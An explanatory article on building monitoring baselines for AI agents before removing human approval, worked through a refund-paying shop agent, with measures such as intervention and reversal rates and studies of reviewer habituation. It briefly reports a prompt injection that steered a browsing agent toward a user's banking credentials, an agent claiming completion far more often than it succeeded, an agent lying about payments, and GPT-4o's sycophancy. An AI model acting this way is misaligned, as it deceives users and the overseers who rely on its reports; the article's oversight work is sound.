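# Monitoring baselines for AI agents before they are given more autonomy, and the detection of behavioural drift

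## What a monitoring baseline is and why it comes before wider autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a message, changing a file or paying a refund. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on its instructions, its tools and the surrounding software as well as on the model. Together with the model version, these make up the agent's configuration.

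Agents increasingly do work that has effects outside a conversation. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent's operator, the organisation that runs it, can require a person to approve each action before it takes effect. But approval takes staff time, and an operator whose agent seems to do well will eventually consider dropping this requirement for some of the work. A monitoring baseline is a record of how the agent behaves before the requirement is dropped. The operator can compare later behaviour with this record, which gives it a chance of noticing behavioural drift, a lasting change in how the agent acts on comparable work.

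### A shop that pays refunds

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds under $50. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes an $18 refund. This counts as a proposal whether or not anyone approves it. A reviewer on the shop's staff then approves it, edits it (for instance, by correcting the amount) or rejects it. The shop has records of these proposals and reviews for 25 working days.

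| Over 25 working days | Number |
|---|---|
| Proposals the agent made | 1,030 |
| Proposals that reviewers rejected | 30 |
| Proposals that reviewers edited and let through | 20 |
| Refunds the shop paid | 1,000 |
| Paid refunds that the shop later reversed | 20 |

The shop paid 1,000 refunds at a rate of 40 a day, 980 of them exactly as the agent proposed and 20 after edits. Reviewers stepped in on 50 of the 1,030 proposals, an intervention rate of just under 5%. After payment, the shop found that 20 of the 1,000 refunds were wrong and undid or corrected them, a reversal rate of 2%. The number of reversals matches the number of edits, which were made before payment, only by coincidence.

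Refunds under $50 are one action category, a set of actions alike in effect, risk and reversibility. The same agent might also answer questions about delivery times and change delivery addresses, and the shop would keep separate records for each. An apology is enough to make up for a wrong delivery time, but a wrong address can send a parcel to a stranger, which nobody can undo once the van has left. If the shop pooled the three records, a handful of lost parcels would be hard to notice among several hundred harmless answers.

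The agent's autonomy level in a category is how much it may do there without a person's approval. Its level for refunds is low now because a reviewer must approve every one. The shop would promote the agent by letting it pay refunds under $50 by itself, and demote it by requiring approval for those refunds again.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency. Agency is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user has more agency and less autonomy. Removing the shop's approval step changes the agent's autonomy, while connecting the agent to the warehouse system changes its agency. If the shop did both on the same morning, it would have trouble working out which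 change caused a bad week.

### What belongs in a baseline

A baseline is a record of how chosen measures were distributed over a stated period, for one action category, one autonomy level and one configuration. The shop's baseline covers those 25 days of refunds under $50, when every refund needed approval and the agent ran with that month's model version, instructions, tools and software. If the shop changes any of these conditions, somebody has to judge how much of the old record still applies.

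The baseline also needs to include the distribution, because an average doesn't show how the reversals were spread over time. Twenty reversals in 25 days average less than one a day, whether they came singly or fifteen of them came on one afternoon after a courier lost a van. The shop needs to know which happened before it can call four reversals in a day unusual.

The idea comes from computer security, where firms have long kept such records of their staff. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by an executive at the security vendor Exabeam, lists what goes into a human user's record: the systems the person opens, typical login patterns and use of data. A large departure from these patterns triggers an investigation. According to the article, such a record does not carry over to agents, because an employee online at 3 a.m. may be a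 warning sign, while an agent may properly work around the clock and call dozens of services within seconds. The shop therefore could not use its old refunds clerk's habits as the norm for the agent that replaced her.

A pre-deployment test score differs from a baseline because it only measures how many set tasks the agent completes correctly. Feng and colleagues note that current evaluation relies mainly on benchmarks of this sort, and argue that developers should measure autonomy separately from capability. The shop may learn from a good score that the agent can apply a refund policy, but not how often customers will send in something the test never included, or how often reviewers will step in. Problems also get past testing. For example, Srikumar and Nguyen describe a hidden instruction in a web page that directed Perplexity's Comet, a browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract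 the user's credentials.

A service target is the level of performance an operator wants, and the operator can set one without observing anything. Suppose the shop accepts a reversal rate of up to 3%. If the rate rose from 2% to 2.8%, the shop would still meet its target, although reversals had become 40% more common. An agent can also miss its target month after month without changing at all. An operator that compares performance only with a target, and not with a baseline, will tend to notice a decline late.

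The $50 ceiling is a fixed limit. The software refuses any refund above it, regardless of the agent's past behaviour, and a single breach would be a fault. Some critics of monitoring would rather rely on constraints like this one. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that relying on constraints alone means assuming that people can predict the failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody predicted. The refund agent supports their point fairly well, since it could approve every $49 claim, honest or not, without reaching the ceiling. Only a comparison with its earlier approvals would reveal this. The limit is still worth having because it caps the loss on each refund in the meantime.

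### Why the record has to come first

Suppose the shop gives the agent more autonomy and a month later finds that it has had to reverse 35 refunds out of 1,000. The shop can compare this with the 20 in its earlier record and investigate whether the increase is due to chance or something else. Without that record, it couldn't tell whether the agent had got worse, because the rate might have been 3.5% all along.

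The shop could partly rebuild the record afterwards, since old payments and reversals are probably still in its accounts. But if reviewers gave verdicts aloud and nobody wrote them down, those verdicts are lost. The reasons behind an action are also hard to recover. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives the example of a log entry showing that an agent opened a file. To judge whether the agent had a reason to open it, one also needs to know its assignment. Some companies are already attempting this kind of reconstruction. Patricia Titus, an executive at the security vendor Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that they are "having to go back in time" because their agents were at work before the controls existed.

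As one fairly good substitute, the shop could keep requiring approval for a random tenth of refunds after the promotion and compare these with the rest. This would give it a record at the old autonomy level, though a later and smaller one. The comparison would not reveal a change that affected both groups alike.

Even a record made early enough may be too small. Twenty reversals are so few that an agent that had not changed could easily produce 14 in one month and 27 in another. A rare and expensive mistake might not occur in 1,000 refunds, and its absence would be weak evidence of how often it will occur in the next 10,000.

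The promotion may also change what is normal. The 2% reversal rate reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, who stopped or altered 50 proposals before any money moved. Without the reviewers, such refunds would go out as proposed, so reversals may rise even if the agent behaves as it did before. The agent or the customers may also behave differently once no person is checking. Waiting longer before the promotion would give the shop more data, but only about how the agent performs with reviewers.

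### Levels, certificates and the missing threshold

Feng and colleagues give the fullest account of what an operator is choosing between. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision, which developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Their five levels take their names from the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" is a person at the controls, not the organisation that runs the agent.)

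They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and tools the same. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when asked. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any time. As a consultant, the user no longer has that control. The agent makes the plan and carries it out, while the user answers its questions, asks for changes or pauses it. At the top level, the user is an observer.

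On this view, a capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, as the shop's agent must today. A strong model is therefore not in itself a reason to give an agent more autonomy. Feng and colleagues call their sketches of the levels "descriptive rather than prescriptive", and they don't specify a number of refunds or a reversal rate at which the shop may move its agent up a level. The levels also describe an agent as a whole, while the shop may want to monitor the agent from a distance as it answers delivery questions and still approve every change of address.

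Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which a third-party body would issue to developers to inform other developers and other agents about how an agent behaves. A certificate could help the shop choose an agent, but it could not replace a baseline, because nobody can know the shop's reversal rate until the agent has worked on the shop's refunds. A shop relying on a certificate would also want to know how many observed actions it was based on, and whether it would still apply if the agent's model changed.

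Srikumar and Nguyen judge that a bank using agents to sign up clients would find it impractically expensive to log every model call, reasoning step and tool use. They recommend that companies match their monitoring to the risk of each deployment, and so monitor an agent running compliance checks on loans far more than one summarising meetings. An operator could sensibly start its baselines with the categories where it is considering giving the agent more autonomy and a mistake would be harmful.

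### How many companies have one

Security specialists already recommend baselines for agents. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, calls baselining one of the most important steps a company can take to stop agents from going rogue or being used by attackers. The article covers a survey that Abnormal AI published on 5 November 2026. According to IT Brew, the survey sampled 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

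The company has an interest in the survey's result. In July, Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026) announced a company product that sets a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent and flags departures from it. This interest does not make the survey wrong, but it is a reason to check how the questions were worded.

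The best-known figure is 46%, and its wording gets stronger as it is repeated. In Abnormal AI's announcement, 46% of security professionals say they are "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. The announcement's headline says teams "can't tell" what normal looks like, and Geller's account says they are "unable to establish safe baselines". IT Brew leads with a different figure, reporting that 43.6% had a difficult time defining normal agent behaviour. Both figures come from the same 525 people, so they probably reflect answers to different questions. The 43.6% may come from a question about obstacles to baselining in general, where difficulty in defining normal activity was among the most frequent answers. If so, it is not specifically about agents.

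Of the reports on the 46% figure, Help Net Security's is closest to the survey question, which asked how well organisations could establish and maintain baselines for normal agent behaviour. Nearly half of respondents chose "not at all effective" and about two in five chose very or extremely effective, leaving only about one in seven in between, which is an odd distribution for a self-rating. This may be because many of the first group have no agent baseline to rate, since only about half of respondents reported keeping baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Other answers are harder to reconcile with the 46%. IT Brew reports that 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively in operation at their organisation, and Help Net Security reports that about 72% thought they were better prepared to spot unusual behaviour from non-human accounts, which include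 agents, than from people.

The survey is decent evidence that many security teams at large companies do not believe they have a working baseline for their agents, but weak evidence of how good the existing baselines are, because nobody checked the respondents' ratings. The shop has an easier job than the respondents because it knows which agent made each proposal, what the customer had asked for and what the reviewer decided. In Help Net Security's article, one software company's security chief gives an example of AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, a team may see the network traffic and still struggle to tell which agent produced it.

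## The measures that make up a baseline for one category of action

The shop first has to decide which of its agent's actions to count together. It then needs definitions strict enough that two people working from the same log would get the same numbers.

### Why each category has its own record

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compares two jobs an agent might do on a company's servers. One is restarting a service, a program that runs continuously for other programs to use. If a restart goes badly, another restart will often fix it. The other is rotating credentials, which means replacing the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to each other. A mistake there cuts off every program that still has an old key and may lock out the engineers who would have to repair the damage. Jarmak concludes that even hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that the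 agent can rotate credentials safely.

The restarts show that the agent follows instructions and can reach the servers. But a restart doesn't replace any keys, so even thousands of restarts would contain no example of the mistake the operator most needs to know about.

Jarmak recommends a separate record for each category of action. Each entry holds the proposed action, the agent's autonomy level at the time, the reviewer's decision, any change the reviewer made, the outcome, and any later reversal or incident.

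Separate records also show changes that a pooled record would hide. Suppose the shop's agent proposed 200 delivery address changes in the same 25 days, and reviewers stepped in on 10 of them. The table adds an imaginary second period of the same length.

| Proposals that reviewers rejected or edited | First 25 days | Next 25 days |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $50 | 50 of 1,030 (4.9%) | 30 of 1,030 (2.9%) |
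| Address changes | 10 of 200 (5.0%) | 30 of 200 (15.0%) |
| Both together | 60 of 1,230 (4.9%) | 60 of 1,230 (4.9%) |

In the second period, reviewers stepped in on three times as many address changes, but someone who watched only the bottom row would not notice. Real figures would rarely cancel out so exactly, but a large category always dominates a pooled rate. Even if refunds had not changed, the jump in address changes would have raised the pooled rate only from 4.9% to 6.5%.

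A pooled rate can also move when neither category has changed, if the mix of actions shifts. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes that a program's maintainers accept or reject) from five coding agents. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of the agents' routine chores, 82.1% of their documentation, 66.1% of their new features and 55.4% of their attempts to make a program run faster. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found that acceptance differed by task type and by agent.

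At those rates, an agent that split its work evenly between documentation and new features would have 74% of it accepted. If documentation fell to a fifth of its work, the figure would drop to 69%, even though the agent did neither job any worse. Pinna and colleagues found such a shift in the pull requests from one agent, Claude Code, where documentation's share fell by 23 percentage points between early and late weeks.

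### How finely to divide

The same reasoning could justify dividing refunds again, by the customer's reason, the product or the country. Each division leaves fewer cases in each group. If the shop split its 20 reversals across ten types of product, it would have about two for each. A type that went from two reversals to four would have doubled its rate, but chance alone often produces changes of that size.

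Pinna and colleagues ran into this problem with a much larger sample. They studied five agents, which make ten pairs, on nine types of task, so there were 90 possible comparisons. They dropped every comparison in which either agent had fewer than ten pull requests, which left 64. With that many tests, a few would look significant by luck, so they required far stronger evidence for each than they would have for a single test. Six comparisons passed, all on bug fixes or new features, where the agents had submitted most of their work.

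One comparison that did not pass illustrates the trade-off. The agent Devin had a lower overall acceptance rate than OpenAI's Codex (61.6% against 77.9%), but a higher one for writing tests (64.7% against 59.6%). A team choosing an agent to write tests would want to know about this exception, but the sample was too small to tell whether it was real.

It is reasonable to put actions in separate categories when the shop might make different decisions about autonomy for them. Refunds for broken mugs and for late mugs can share a record because both cost less than $50 and the shop can correct either. Address changes differ from refunds in risk and reversibility, so the shop shouldn't combine the two just because 200 is a small sample. If a category has too few cases to support a decision, the shop can keep requiring approval for it.

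Within a category, the shop can label each proposal with its reason, product and country. This takes very little effort and doesn't split the baseline into smaller ones. If reversals later cluster in one product, the shop can use the labels to spot it.

### Five measures and their denominators

The table defines five measures for one category at one autonomy level, and gives the values that the shop's records allow.

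| Measure | What the shop counts | What it divides by | When it measures | Refunds, first 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action volume | Proposals and, separately, executed actions | Working days | On the day of the proposal or action | 41.2 proposals and 40 refunds a day |
| Completion rate | Requests that reached a correct end | All requests that came to the agent | After a check of the result | Unknown |
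| Intervention rate | Proposals that a reviewer rejected or edited | All proposals sent for review | At the reviewer's decision or the deadline for it | 50 of 1,030 (4.9%) |
| Reversal rate | Executed actions that someone later undid or corrected because they were wrong | All executed actions | After a fixed follow-up period | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Satisfaction | Favourable ratings | All ratings received | Once the customer has the result, and again weeks later | Unknown |

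The shop has no value for completion because its records begin with the agent's proposals, and none for satisfaction because it hasn't asked its customers. It would have to start collecting both before the promotion.

### Action volume

Volume is easy to count and is often the first measure to change when something breaks. If the agent suddenly makes 80 proposals a day, it may be proposing each refund twice. If it makes five, it may have lost access to the orders. But after a big sale the shop should expect more refund proposals even if the agent hasn't changed, so the shop needs to log incoming requests too. Proposals per request are a better guide to duplicates than proposals per day.

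An agent can also repeat the same actions many times before it proposes anything. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent metrics, includes a loop rate, which is one minus the ratio of distinct actions to total actions. Suppose the agent looks up the same order six times and then proposes a refund. Only two of its seven actions are distinct, so its loop rate is 1 − 2/7, or about 71%. The reviewer would see only the proposal, which would look ordinary. The measure is crude because some repetition is sensible, such as checking again whether a payment has cleared, but a rise from the agent's usual level would be worth investigating.

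Volume reveals nothing about quality. An agent that paid 40 wrong refunds every day would have a perfectly steady volume.

### Completion rate

Of the agent's 1,030 proposals, 1,000 (97.1%) led to a paid refund. This isn't the agent's completion rate, because it leaves out customers whose requests the agent dropped, or mistook for questions about delivery, before proposing anything. It also leaves out refusals. If a customer asks for a refund on a mug bought three years ago and the shop's policy doesn't allow it, a polite refusal should count as a correctly completed request.

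The shop needs evidence other than the agent's own report to know whether a request ended correctly. Jarmak reports 1,750 runs in which four models worked on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs, so an operator that counted submissions would have recorded a completion rate of 100%. An external check found that the model had solved the task in only 44% of those runs.

A technical success signal can mislead in the same way. A server command returns a number when it finishes, and zero means that no error occurred. Jarmak points out that a restart command can return zero even though the service never becomes healthy again. The operator should therefore wait, send the service a request, and count the restart as complete only if it responds. In the shop, the equivalent signal is the payment provider's message that it has accepted the refund. If the customer has closed the card,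 the money may come back to the shop, so the shop has to wait until the money reaches the customer before it counts the request as complete.

Completion rate is a good way to detect an agent that gives up or whose tools have stopped working, but not one that gets the expected result in the wrong way. Lassiter and Bent describe a store's agent that should confirm that a returned item has arrived, put it back into stock and refund the customer, but sometimes only pays the refund. If the store checks only whether the customer has the money, it will count both versions as complete. It will also count the task as complete if the agent lies about having paid promptly and in full, unless somebody finds out.

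### Intervention rate

The shop's 50 interventions consist of 30 rejections (2.9% of proposals) and 20 edits (1.9%). The other 980 proposals went through as the agent had written them, which gives an unmodified approval rate of 95.1%.

The intervention rate should include both rejections and edits, but the shop should also be able to see them separately. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query an agent writes, but only after correcting the period it covers, the customer whose data it reads or the system it runs on. The approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would make a serious mistake every time without the reviewer. The record therefore has to include what each edit changed. If 18 of the shop's 20 edits fixed typing errors in the message to the customer, the agent is performing better than if 18 of them corrected the amount. Jarmak advises settling the categories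 of edit before anyone looks at the rates. Otherwise, a team keen to promote its agent could decide afterwards that most corrections were trivial.

The choice of denominator can affect a measured rate more than the agent's behaviour does. If the shop counted only the refunds it paid, it would find 1,000, of which reviewers had edited 20, and report an intervention rate of 2.0%. The 30 rejected proposals never became payments, so they would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Jarmak calls this survivorship bias.

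Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two measures of autonomy. The first is the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completed successfully, and it deliberately leaves out failed tasks. They tested agents on benchmarks without a human reviewer, counting each action that would have needed approval and assuming that a person would have approved it. In failed runs the agent often attempted one blocked action after another, and a real user would soon have stopped it, so including those runs would have inflated the count. The second measure, the share of tasks completed with no more than a given number of interventions, includes failed tasks in the denominator. Leaving out failed tasks makes sense for comparing agent designs on the same tasks, but in the shop real reviewers turned down real proposals, and those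 30 rejections are some of the best evidence it has.

Timed-out proposals, which expire because no reviewer gets to them before a deadline, are harder to count. The shop had none, but suppose it had 70 on top of the 1,030. If the shop ignored them, its unmodified approval rate would stay at 95.1%. Including them would lower the rate to 89.1% (980 of 1,100), which more fairly reflects how many proposals went through untouched. It would also lower the intervention rate from 4.9% to 4.5%, because no reviewer rejected or edited the extra 70, and so make the agent look slightly better. The best solution is to report all the outcomes together.

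| Outcome, with 70 timed-out proposals added | Number | Share of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without changes | 980 | 89.1% |
| Edited and approved | 20 | 1.8% |
| Rejected | 30 | 2.7% |
| Timed out | 70 | 6.4% |

Jarmak's formulas divide by the number of "reviewed proposals". Jarmak also wants timed-out proposals included, so "reviewed" must mean sent for review, whether or not a reviewer opened the proposal.

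Published figures depend on similar choices. Pinna and colleagues counted only closed pull requests on which someone other than the creator had left a review or comment, and found that maintainers had accepted 68.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* puts Copilot's overall acceptance at 45%. The filter may explain only part of the gap, since the two samples may differ in other ways. A team that wanted to compare its own agent with an outside figure would need to know which pull requests that figure included.

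"Intervention" also has more than one meaning. Lassiter and Bent report one definition that covers any occasion on which a supervisor has to step in, through manual approval, rollback or another correction. By that definition the shop's current rate is 100%, because a person approves every refund. The rate would fall sharply on the day of the promotion, even if the agent's behaviour didn't change. The definition also combines errors that reviewers stopped with errors that somebody repaired later, and the shop needs to tell these apart.

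An operator also has to decide what counts as one intervention. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an agent receives a to-do list of ten items by email. If the user vouches for the email once, the agent can work through all ten items without asking again. If not, it may have to ask ten times. A shop that let its reviewers approve refunds in batches would have the same problem, and could avoid it by counting each refund separately.

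The intervention rate reveals faults that a reviewer can see in the proposal, before they cause harm. It misses faults that the reviewer can't see or is too tired or rushed to look for. After promotion, the agent pays most refunds by itself, and the shop has an intervention rate only for those it still sends to a reviewer.

### Reversal rate

The denominator of the reversal rate is the number of executed actions, because nobody can reverse a refund that never went out. Some mistakes are discovered only weeks later, so the shop should assign each reversal to the day of the original refund and track every refund for the same length of time.

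*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a large example of what happens to a reversal rate when volume grows. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the software company studied set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within twelve months, with the help of AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

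When a developer wants to undo a change at this company, he or she submits another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about flat, and even declined slightly. But a flat share of a growing total is a growing number. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, each developer was producing 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. (The 1.8 is lower than the raw 2.09 because it comes from a model of how each developer's output changed with AI use, which excludes growth across the whole company from other causes.)

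If the shop's agent went from 40 refunds a day to 80 and the reversal rate stayed at 2%, the number of reversals every 25 days would rise from 20 to 40. Staff would have twice as many annoyed customers to write to, but the rate alone would not show the increase. The baseline should therefore include the number of reversals as well as the rate.

He and colleagues read the flat share of reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right. They warn that growing volume dilutes this share, and that reverts miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that has become harder to maintain. Some of the dilution probably comes from timing. If developers take a few weeks to discover a bad change, this month's reverts concern last month's smaller batch of pull requests, but the calculation divides them by this month's larger one. Human review also fell behind, as the company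 had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before but 3.1 times as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to about 84%.

They also looked for damage that developers had repaired without a revert. Within seven days of a pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, the same developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same collection of code than after other pull requests. The developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the most likely explanation for the extra fixes is that these developers were busier in general, rather than that the code was bad. The comparison is clever but rough, because the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

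Errors are reversed only if someone finds them, and some kinds are easier to find than others. A customer who is refunded $8 for an $18 mug will write in, but one who is refunded $28 probably won't. The shop's 20 reversals may therefore include most of the underpayments and hardly any of the overpayments.

To estimate how many errors it has missed, the shop can pick 100 refunds at random from the 980 it never reversed and have somebody recheck each one. If two turn out to be wrong, there are probably about 20 such errors among the 980. Together with the 20 known errors, this would put the true error rate nearer 4% than 2%. An estimate based on two cases is rough, but it is still useful, since a reversal rate can fall simply because people have stopped looking. If the shop repeats the check every month, it can tell whether there are fewer errors or people are just finding fewer of them.

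Suppose five customers receive correct refunds, then find that their mugs are only chipped, decide to keep them and send the money back. The shop has now undone 25 refunds, but its reversal rate is still 2.0% because the rate includes only actions that were wrong when the agent took them.

So somebody has to record a reason for every reversal, and the reason is sometimes a matter of opinion, such as whether the agent should have asked for a photograph of the mug. It helps if that person is not the one who wants to give the agent more autonomy. The shop should also keep the total of 25, since a sudden rise in "changes of mind" might mean that staff are using that label to cover mistakes.

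**Actions that nobody can undo.** Nobody can reverse a wrong address change once the van has left, so reporting "0% reversals" for this category would be true but very misleading. The correct entry is "not applicable". The shop can instead wait until the parcels should have arrived, then calculate what share of the address changes that took effect were wrong. This takes more work than counting reversals because the errors don't appear in payment records, so the shop depends on customers to report them.

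The rate would also come too late to help the people whose parcels were misdelivered. Jarmak recommends permanently requiring human approval for irreversible actions with far-reaching effects when no realistic record could justify the risk. Deleting a company's only copy of its customer database would qualify, but sending a mug to the wrong address would not.

### Satisfaction

Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that are favourable. The shop should report it with the share of customers who responded, since 90% approval from a tenth of customers leaves the views of the rest unknown. Of the five measures, satisfaction is the most likely to reveal a correct refund that came with a curt or confusing message, but it is poor at revealing errors that please customers.

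OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests before the release generally looked fine. An A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while the others kept the old one, suggested that people liked the new model. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much they use the product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI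 followed the users' signals over the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, adding them to the signals that reward the model for its answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI therefore used approval both as part of the model's training and to judge whether that training had worked. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

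User feedback still has value despite this episode. OpenAI lists it among the signals it watched in the two days after the release, before it decided that something was wrong, so feedback from a much larger number of users may have helped to expose the fault. But the ratings couldn't replace a measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI didn't have.

A refund agent could easily raise customer satisfaction by approving every claim, since customers with weak claims would be delighted and those with good claims would have no reason to object. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may help with a chatbot whose flattery users eventually tire of, but a customer who received $10 too much in March will probably still be pleased in June. The shop would learn more by comparing satisfaction with the average refund and the share of claims the agent rejects.

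### Which movements are informative together

Jarmak regards a rising unmodified approval rate as a reason not to promote an agent if rollbacks are rising too, although on its own it looks like a good reason to promote one. Suppose the shop's agent again makes 1,030 proposals in its next 25 days. Reviewers reject only 15 and edit 10, and the shop pays 1,015 refunds and later reverses 45 of them. Unmodified approvals have risen from 95.1% to 97.6%, and reversals from 2.0% to 4.4%.

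It helps to add the faults that people found before payment to those they found after it. There were 50 interventions and 20 reversals in the first period, and 25 and 45 in the second. Each period therefore had 70 faults, assuming nobody reversed a refund that a reviewer had already edited. The shop would expect the total to stay the same if the agent were making as many mistakes as before and its reviewers were letting more of them through. If the total had risen to 100, the agent would probably have got worse, or its cases harder. The total is only a rough guide, since some edits are a matter of taste and some errors are never found.

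The opposite pattern, in which interventions rise while reversals stay at 2%, can hide a decline in the agent's work. The reviewers may simply have become fussier, but the agent may instead be making more mistakes, with the reviewers catching the extra ones. In that case the reversal rate is steady only because of the reviewers, and it would rise if the shop gave the agent more autonomy. Reading a few dozen of the edits should be enough to tell which explanation is right.

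If interventions and reversals both fall, the agent may have improved. Before concluding that it has, the shop should check that people are still looking for errors as carefully as before, for example by repeating the random check of 100 refunds.

If the agent proposes more refunds while the number of customer requests stays level, this suggests that it is refunding some people twice. Customer satisfaction wouldn't reveal this, and the number of reversed refunds would reveal it only if someone in accounts noticed the second payment. If satisfaction and the average refund rise together, the agent has probably become more generous, and the shop should look at the kinds of claims the agent used to refuse.

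## Whether approvals and corrections measure the agent or its reviewers

The shop's reviewers rejected or edited 50 of the agent's 1,030 proposals. Perhaps only 50 were faulty, or perhaps 100 were and the reviewers noticed half. The intervention rate is 4.9% either way, so a low rate can come from a competent agent or from inattentive reviewers.

The table shows how many faulty proposals the agent could have made, given the same 50 interventions. A proposal is faulty if a careful reviewer with the same information would have rejected or edited it. The table assumes that every intervention was justified.

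| Share of faulty proposals that reviewers catch | Faulty proposals | Fault rate | Faulty proposals that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 75% | 67 | 6.5% | 17 |
| 50% | 100 | 9.7% | 50 |
| 25% | 200 | 19.4% | 150 |

The shop later reversed 20 refunds, so the top row is probably too optimistic. But the shop can't tell from its intervention rate which of the other rows is right.

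A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

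Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes start to approve by reflex. They admit that they have no direct measure of the code's quality and that developers updated the main agents during the period, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more. But when they modelled each reviewer's decisions, approval tended to rise with the number of reviews the person had done and hardly at all with the date, which counts against the explanation that the agents had improved.

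The study's other evidence is weaker. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but we would expect the same pattern if the agents had improved and the people hadn't. Better code would also attract fewer comments. The study therefore provides good evidence that approval rates drift, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

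### Automation complacency

The less flattering explanation is known in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, as automation complacency. It is a decline in how well a person monitors an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the empirical studies of it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. The finding rests on multiple studies, though all of them predate today's AI agents.

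A reviewer who approves refunds while answering the phone is more likely to miss the agent's mistakes than one who only reviews. In the weeks before Christmas, a shop's intervention rate might fall simply because the phone rings more often. The shop should record what else its reviewers were doing during the baseline period, or it may later mistake such a fall for an improvement in the agent.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists other influences that experiments have established, including how complex the task is and how much the automation's reliability varies. It also gives the remedy of returning control to the person from time to time. The shop could have each reviewer handle a few refund requests a day without a proposal from the agent.

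Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that many of these errors are wrongly blamed on complacency and come instead from how people make decisions under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the person's skills and the design of the system. Suppose a customer sends a blurred photograph and the reviewer can't tell whether the mug is broken. Accepting the agent's proposal may then be sensible. If so, asking the customer for a better photograph might help, but telling the reviewer to concentrate would not. The shop needs to know how many faults its reviewers miss whatever the cause, but it also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

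### Approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The post describes the problem as approval fatigue, in which people have to click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In auto mode, the company's alternative, a classifier model decides in the user's place whether to allow or block each action.

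A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval share at 97%. Anthropic was defending a new default, so it had some interest in making manual approval look weak. Careful reviewers could also have approved this many commands, because most were probably safe. The same post reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action, so they evidently don't agree to everything. They may read plans more carefully, or a plan may contain more to disagree with.

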